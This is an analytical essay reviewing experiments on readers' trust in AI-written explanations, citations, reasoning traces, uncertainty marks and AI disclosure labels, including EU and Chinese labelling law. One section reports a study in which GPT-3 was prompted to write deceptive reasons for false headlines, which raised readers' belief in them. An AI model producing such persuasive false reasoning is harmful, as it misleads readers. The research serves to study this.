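When a language model picks one of four answers to a question, it assigns each a probability, which users normally don't see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used such probabilities to measure the model's confidence and compared it with readers' confidence. Their 301 participants saw exam-style or trivia questions, each with an answer and an explanation by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

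The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing each with the share of answers that were right. If readers are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% are right, they are off by 30 points. Readers of GPT-3.5's multiple-choice answers were off by about 29 points on average, mostly because they were overconfident, while the model's probabilities were off by much less. Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Readers who expected better would have looked overconfident.

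The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' confidence and readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, while readers' confidence was higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These rates correspond to a *d*′ of roughly 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The models' probabilities were useful for identifying wrong answers, but their explanations conveyed little of that information.

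In another experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations of different lengths, worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated certainty. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with the briefest version, and most confident in those with long ones. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version.

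Readers also took the wording at face value. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence and "I am sure" raised it, although the prompt had determined which phrase they saw. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers reanalyzed only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one. Outside an experiment, a reader with the same doubt could check another source.

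Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may explain why default explanations sound so convincing. Developers train models partly on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Fluent prose probably adds to the effect, though none of the experiments here tests fluency separately. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* uses the word "epistemia" for the error of treating plausible language as a substitute for truth.

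### Citations that few readers check

A citation should make an answer easier to check, but it can also persuade people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, each a bracketed number that showed a web address when the mouse was over it. Some participants got addresses that a search engine had found for their answer, while others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

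Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. The 0.13 estimate is weak support for their conclusion that even random citations raise trust, because a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives it a margin of error of about ±0.2.

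A better argument for the same conclusion is that participants rarely checked the citations. They pointed at one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. In the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked identical, so they should have had about the same effect. Random citations scored lower overall, but the checked answers cannot explain why. The checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, and there were so few that they could lower the group's average by only about 0.06 points. The groups may have differed by chance, in which case an unchecked random citation probably raises trust about as much as a relevant one.

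The paper's abstract also reports a decrease in trust when participants checked citations. This is a correlation, because participants chose whether to check. Ding and colleagues interpret it through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them, so those who already doubt an answer are more likely to check. Their data fit this reading, because participants' trust in later answers did not fall after they checked a citation, even a random one. That result is also discouraging, since an irrelevant source should have made them warier, but a web address alone may not have shown them that the source was irrelevant.

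### Reasons for a wrong verdict

An explanation can give reasons for a false claim as easily as for a true one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their own. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were wrong. For these, the researchers had GPT-3 generate reasons, which they call deceptive explanations, by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because" about false headlines.

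A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a reason raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and reasons strengthened that effect too. (The trivia items are less reliable. The paper's sample item counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders really are bright orange.)

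The paper's title refers to a different comparison, which the researchers had not planned. Participants changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This difference may reflect the limits of the rating scale rather than better arguments by GPT-3 for falsehoods. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem and shows that the reasons themselves did harm.

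Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when their logic was faulty. Danry and colleagues classified an explanation as logically valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" event. GPT-3's reason for calling it true was that the organisation had announced a bus tour. Even if it had, the headline would not follow. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, a decrease about as large as the average increase from giving a reason. (One sentence in the preprint reports an increase in belief from invalid explanations, but the coefficient and the section's heading both indicate a decrease.) Validity had no clear effect on belief in true headlines.

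Readers can notice a gap in an argument without knowing the subject, so checking the logic is useful for novices. But that check won't catch a false premise if the reasoning built on it is valid. If Petra's guide had told her to set a certain option because it keeps the database running after a restart, the advice would have been logical but wrong, since the option no longer existed.

Participants who claimed to know more about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after reading deceptive explanations. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated their own expertise highly were not significantly better at judging the model's answers.

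### Reasoning that readers cannot verify

Some models produce a reasoning trace, a long series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Companies often show users a summary of the trace or an explanation written afterwards. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces, summaries or later explanations help people spot wrong answers. They recruited 125 people with a high-school education and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

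The last column of the table is calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

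Palod and colleagues found that one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They conclude that traces do the same, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't support this. Participants who saw traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told the two apart as well as participants who saw both sides. With only 25 people in each group, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the experiment cannot show which format is best. However, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers in every group except the one that saw both sides.

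Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the explanation helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't. The published rates imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful-seeming explanations were wrong, compared with about 56% of the others. Readers therefore relied heavily on how helpful an explanation seemed, although this was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

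Participants called one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind, and traces least often, at 57%. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after DeepSeek R1 had answered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and understandable, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they cannot directly see whether it is faithful. Even a faithful explanation may describe how a model reached a wrong answer.

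### Explanations and underlying evidence

Explanations can improve people's decisions without making them better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |

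The increase in the first row is statistically significant, but the small drop in the second is not. Participants made more correct decisions with explanations because they followed the advice more often and most of it was right. If the advice had been right for only a quarter of the cars, the same rates would not have improved their decisions.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When these agreed, people followed right advice more often (80.0%, compared with 70.8% when the separate verdicts were hidden) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. The agreement of other experts is one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for novices, but it is strongest when the experts reach their conclusions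 independently, and here both verdicts came from the same model. A text that offers several reasons for one conclusion might reassure readers in a similar way.

Underlying evidence gives readers something to compare an explanation with. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. They could accept a verdict or say that it needed more research. All of them saw the system's certainty as a percentage and could click to open two source documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

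Explanations made people check less. Of those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. Warren and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, so this is better evidence about checking than a correlation. The drop in checking did not measurably harm people's judgment. Participants accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, but these differences could easily be due to chance. All three groups had a *d*′ of about 1, compared with about 0.3 for the people judging car prices. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but it makes sense that people judge better when they can read the sources. Most participants with explanations still opened at least one document for each claim, which may have been enough to judge it.

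Participants who used the explanations more often tended to trust the system more, and those who used the evidence more often tended to trust it less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints this experiment, reports the same pattern. Reading the evidence may cause distrust by exposing the system's mistakes, or people who already distrust the system may go to the evidence first. One participant described the second case: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

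When Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names from documents, some participants tried to judge each document's reliability from its format and language. They most often looked for statistics, and some found documents with figures more credible, even though nothing showed where the figures came from.

Sources can nevertheless reduce reliance on wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) and others in which sources had this effect, while a model's explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' results, because an answer with a citation can win more trust on average and still lose the trust of readers who open the source and find that it contradicts the answer. The size of the effect depends heavily on how many readers open the source. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier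 studies only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. In their own study, where the documents opened beside the claim, all but three participants opened at least one.

### Effort that readers can no longer infer

Long explanations, references and chains of reasoning, like code comments, used to take a person some work, so they were weak evidence of care. A writer can now get them from a model with almost no effort. Confident wording also used to carry a risk, because a colleague who says "I am sure" and is wrong loses some credibility. But Steyvers and colleagues got a model to write "I am sure" by asking for it, and Danry and colleagues got one to give reasons both for and against the same headline.

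These features therefore seem to mislead readers most when they think a person wrote the text. Someone who believes that an engineer wrote a long, well-referenced guide will take its length and references as signs of the engineer's work. Someone who knows that a model wrote it has a reason to ignore them. This is an inference, because none of the experiments in this section varied the stated author. Nahar and colleagues found that people rated flawed arguments much higher under a human name, which is consistent with this inference, but they did not vary the length or confidence of the arguments.

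A human name may not add much trust. Participants here knew about the AI, and longer explanations and bracketed numbers still raised their trust. They may respond to such features out of habit, whoever the author is. If so, an AI label would do little to protect them. Either account could explain why people rated tidy but inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and why programmers copied more of a model's code when it had comments.

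An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by giving readers right and wrong setup guides in short and long versions, each under an engineer's name or an AI label. If readers treat length as a sign of human effort, extra length should raise acceptance of wrong guides more under the engineer's name. If they respond to length out of habit, the increase should be about the same under both.

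## Which labels and reading aids reduce both errors

A good remedy for misplaced trust reduces misuse by more than it increases disuse. Whether a label does this depends partly on how many texts are wrong. When most are right, a label that makes readers warier can cause more disuse than the misuse it prevents. Most studies of label wording used only accurate text, so they can detect a risk of disuse but not a fall in misuse.

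### Telling readers that a person edited the text

Matveev and Matveeva (2026), in *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, gave 183 people, mostly Russian students, the same accurate text of about 280 words on superconductors. A third saw no note about the author. The others saw a sentence at the end stating either that AI had created the text or that AI had created it and a human had edited it.

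| Note after the text | Trust (1–7) | Intention to use or share (1–7) | Comprehension (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| AI-generated | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| AI-generated, human-edited | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The plain AI note lowered trust by 1.48 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) and intention to use the text by 1.10. Mentioning a human editor removed almost all of this effect. Comprehension did not differ significantly, but participants saw the note only after reading the text, so it had little chance to affect their comprehension.

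The trust penalty is more than five times the drop in reliability ratings that Reis and colleagues found for medical advice. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the human-edited group has the highest comprehension score in one table, but the differences in another imply that it had the lowest. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether mentioning a person helps. Altay and Gilardi found no detectable penalty when readers learned that a journalist had written an article and AI had improved it. In Reis and colleagues' first experiment, crediting a physician and AI together lowered reliability ratings as much as crediting AI alone.

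Even if mentioning an editor restores trust, it makes that trust better calibrated only if the editor caught errors. As with setup guides that a model writes and engineers sign, readers are right to trust an edited guide more if the editor ran every step. If the editor only tidied the prose, readers who skip their own checks because an editor is mentioned will encounter all of the model's errors.

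A more specific note might help, such as "Ana Ruiz ran all ten steps on version 8.2 on 3 November". Readers could see which errors her work would have caught and whether it covered their version. None of these experiments tested such a note. Readers would also have to believe it, and the learners who did not believe their teaching assistant was human put less work into the coding tutorial.

### Longer notices and general warnings

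A more detailed notice about AI use can lower readers' trust, even when it mentions human review. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read twelve short news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles had no notice. For the other eight, some participants saw a one-line notice about AI's role, and the rest saw a paragraph that listed what AI had done, stated that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The results cover 34 people, because six said they had missed or not read a notice despite being told to read it.

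| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3–15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3–15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The rise in checking looks like the most useful result, because a reader who checks a text can reject it if it is wrong and keep it if it is right. However, some of the rise may have come from the order of the sessions, since the articles without notices always came first. Participants had to use a token to see an article's source and believed they had only a few, and eight said they used one because they had reached the last article. More participants mentioned interest in the topic (22) than trust (19) as a reason for checking. A token showed only the original news organisation's name and headline, which would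 rarely expose an error.

Prajod and colleagues did not vary whether the articles were accurate, so they could not tell whether the drop in trust in lifestyle articles was a mistake. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed notice. Most of those who preferred the one-line notice suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail. A reader can consistently want information that lowers her trust, and she may value the address for reporting errors even if she never subscribes.

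Some notices warn that a text may be wrong instead of describing how it was made. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI systems. Each paragraph had no warning, a plain or bold warning at the end, or a banner at the top. The warning's position did not significantly affect how much participants said it had influenced them. This measure is doubtful, because people who saw no warning still rated a warning's influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for bold type.

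The paper's subtitle says that disclaimers create overconfidence. The evidence is a few written comments. One participant wrote that the warning made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased confidence in the information. Warnings could plausibly have that effect, but Todkar did not compare accurate paragraphs with inaccurate ones, so the study could not measure overconfidence.

### Marking the doubtful parts

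A label or warning usually covers a whole text, although the error may be in one sentence. Showing uncertainty claim by claim could help readers decide where to look. Suppose Petra's guide has ten steps and she can check each in half a minute. Software marks the two steps it rates least certain. When a guide contains a faulty step, the software marks it in four cases out of five. As before, following a faulty guide wastes 60 minutes, and 15% of guides are faulty.

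| What the reader does | Minutes checking | Expected minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Checks every step | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Checks the two marked steps | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Checks two steps at random | 1 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

Accurate marks on doubtful steps would reduce misuse with little extra effort, and they need not cause disuse, because the reader tests those steps and still uses the guide. Marks no better than chance help very little. They could do harm if readers who would otherwise have checked every step assumed someone had verified the unmarked ones.

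Ibrahim and colleagues describe promising ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty, such as examining individual words or comparing several answers to the same question, though they say reliable estimates are harder to get from language models than from earlier prediction systems. Steyvers and colleagues' results support the idea of showing readers this uncertainty, since readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. But that experiment used whole answers to exam questions, so it doesn't show how people would read a long page with only some of its claims marked.

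Links to evidence also let readers check a particular claim, but only if readers open the links. Nearly all of Warren and colleagues' participants opened at least one document when it was beside the claim, whereas Ding and colleagues' participants rarely looked at a bracketed citation. Placement may therefore matter more than the number of links. A list of sources may reduce disuse. Prajod and colleagues describe an experiment by Toff and Simon in which naming an article's sources reduced the loss of trust caused by an AI label. For a setup guide, the best evidence may be a command that shows whether the last step worked.

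### Help that changes with the reader's trust

A wary reader may need reasons to consider a text, and a trusting reader may need reasons to doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested assistance that changed with the user's trust in this way. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

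Both errors were linked to doctors' level of trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the right ones when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the assistant give reasons supporting its answer when trust was 4 or below, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting reasons reduced rejection of right advice by 13 to 31% at low trust, and the opposing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23% at high trust. The sum of the two error rates also fell in both cases, so the drop in one error was larger than any rise in the other. Showing the supporting reasons every time did not help as much, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

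Those experiments used a simulated assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. They then repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

| Trust before the question | Measure | Fixed assistance | Adapted assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Sum of both error rates | 83.5% | 68.2% |
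| Either | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A sum of 83.5% means that participants accepted right advice only 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With adapted assistance, the difference was 31.8 points, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. No other remedy in this section has such direct evidence on both errors.

One weakness of the comparison is that the assistance may have changed people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may have involved different people or problems from those in the other. When Srinivasan and Thomason looked at every disagreement, regardless of trust, counter-explanations still helped in almost all cases, though not as much.

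Applying the method to ordinary reading would be difficult. Participants reported their trust after every problem, once they knew the right answer, and a help page has no such reports. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from people's earlier interactions, but in new sessions the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51. The method also treats high trust as a problem even when the assistant deserves it. Choosing arguments based on a person's state of mind could become manipulation, so Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

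A simpler form of help, a ten-second pause after the advice, reduced errors when trust was high, although it added no information. A message that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help, and it was untrue because the assistant did no extra reasoning. Pauses therefore seem better suited to reducing misuse than disuse. A static guide could borrow from the counter-explanations by describing next to each step when that step fails, but unlike the assistant, it would show the same text to trusting and wary readers.

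### Warnings before people read

*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which the International Panel on the Information Environment compared remedies for AI-generated misinformation. The most consistent remedy was to give people information before they read a text, such as a short account of how AI systems generate content, a reminder that these systems make mistakes, or a prompt to think about accuracy. These measures lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If half of readers would otherwise have believed a false text, a drop of that size would reduce that share to between 33% and 43%.

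Valenzuela and Herasimenka give no figures for true texts, which could change the verdict. If readers accepted 80% of true texts and the stronger warning lowered belief in those by 0.43 standard deviations too, acceptance would fall to 66%. Among 80 true and 20 false texts, the warning would then prevent about 3 cases of misuse and cause about 11 of disuse. The effect on true texts could be smaller. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a short description of generative AI made readers less suspicious of an accurate article with an AI label, so advance information might reduce disuse as well.

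The type of warning matters when readers are mistaken about the author. A reminder that AI makes mistakes would not have helped Petra, who thought an engineer had written the explanation. A prompt to consider whether each step is right applies whoever the author is.

The panel found labels much less dependable, and the Social Science Research Council's summary advises against relying on them alone. Valenzuela and Herasimenka warn that a badly designed label can backfire, as the red notice on Chinese science posts did by raising belief in false posts. They also note that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that most experiments used fixed passages of text, although chatbots seem more persuasive.

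### What a missing label means under the law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains two duties that affect written explanations. One requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output so that software can detect it, though readers don't normally see these marks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply.

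The other duty requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this visibly if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission (2026) discusses this exception in guidelines published on 20 July, which the law firm CMS notes are not binding.

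A guide to installing a database probably doesn't count as informing the public on a matter of public interest, so Petra's vendor could leave off a visible label even if nobody had tested the steps. The law firm William Fry, discussing a draft of the guidelines, concludes that the other duty, to add a machine-readable mark, likely excludes comments inside source code but covers documentation that the same system writes separately.

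In Europe, then, if the publisher of an unlabelled text on a matter of public interest has obeyed the law, either a person wrote the text or someone reviewed it and an identifiable party is responsible for it. How reliable unlabelled texts are therefore depends partly on how thorough the reviews are. Suppose that people write 100 articles, 5% of which are wrong, and models write another 100, of which 80 have been reviewed and carry no label. If thorough reviews leave errors in only 3% of those 80, about 4% of all unlabelled articles are wrong. If the reviewers miss everything and the models' error rate stays at 15%, over 9% of unlabelled articles are wrong. Given Petra's costs, checking is worthwhile above about 8%, so she should check unlabelled articles in the second case but not in the first. She cannot tell from the missing label which case she is in. Having a responsible party doesn't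 guarantee accuracy either, since Deloitte and KPMG were answerable for reports that contained false claims.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, have no comparable exception for edited text. Services such as chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice to generated text and a hidden one to the file's metadata. People who post generated content must declare it. Online platforms check posts and label them as AI-generated if they find the hidden notice, possibly AI-generated if the poster declared it, or suspected to be AI-generated if they find only other traces.

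If everyone complied with the labelling rules, a missing notice would be stronger evidence of a human author in China than in Europe. But a service in China may supply text without a visible notice if the user asks and accepts the duty to label it. Copying that text into a post leaves the file's metadata behind, so if the user doesn't disclose that AI wrote it, the platform has to detect this some other way. A missing notice may therefore mean only that the platform failed to detect AI text, and a notice of suspected AI use is the platform's guess.

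### Disclosure in computer science research

Computer science researchers have had AI disclosure rules since 2023, but many of their statements give little information about where errors might be. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found such rules at 35 of 65 leading conferences. They asked 109 researchers how necessary it is to disclose different uses of AI. They also analysed 13,867 statements from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, or accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

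| Use of AI | Need to disclose (1–5) | ICLR statements mentioning it | EMNLP statements mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating artificial data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed using AI to polish prose, which researchers considered among the least important uses to mention. They may have used AI for this far more often than to generate data, so the pattern doesn't prove that they hid other uses. But while 71% of the researchers expected authors to accept responsibility for the work, only 23% of the ICLR disclosure statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, which suggests that some authors were complying with a rule rather than describing what they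 had done.

A missing statement is weak evidence too. Almost half of the conferences had no rule, and 36% of the ICLR submissions contained no statement although the conference encouraged one. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposed template, authors name the tasks they gave to AI, describe how they checked the results and take responsibility for the paper. An author might write, for example, that two people tested the generated code. Readers could use this, like a note that an engineer ran all ten steps, to decide what still needs checking.

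Researchers in the survey thought disclosure was less necessary when people had supervised the AI closely. The European exception follows similar reasoning, but readers of an undisclosed text cannot tell how closely people supervised the AI.

### Honesty, accountability and unlabelled text

Labels might be worth having even if they didn't help readers judge texts better. A vendor that puts an engineer's name on steps she never ran deceives its customers, even if the steps work. Readers may also object to machine-written text for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as many would in a letter of condolence. In focus groups reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), participants doubted that labels for AI-generated images would work well in practice but still considered them helpful for identifying such images. The European Commission gives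 both kinds of reason for its rules: people should know when they encounter AI-generated content, and knowing should help them calibrate their trust.

A notice that says only "AI" isn't enough for accountability, because a reader who finds a faulty step needs to know who will correct it. The notice can also give a name and an address. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosure can protect authors too, since a statement made in advance is evidence of how much AI they used if a detector later wrongly flags the paper. But disclosure can also expose authors to prejudice, for example by revealing that they needed help with English.

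Critics can reply that when some texts are labelled, readers may assume that a person wrote or checked the rest. A law with wide exceptions could then increase misuse of the texts it exempts. The evidence for this is limited. Altay and Gilardi found no detectable change in belief in unlabelled headlines when others carried an AI label. But their participants had not spent years under a labelling law, and people who come to expect labels may infer more from a missing one.

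A false byline deceives readers whatever they infer about other texts, so this objection doesn't justify one. It is a reason to label more texts and to explain what a missing label means. One of Prajod and colleagues' participants suggested adding a short notice to articles written entirely by people, which would leave fewer texts without a label. But such a notice could also cause misuse, because Nahar and colleagues' readers rated flawed arguments almost a point higher when a notice credited them to a person.
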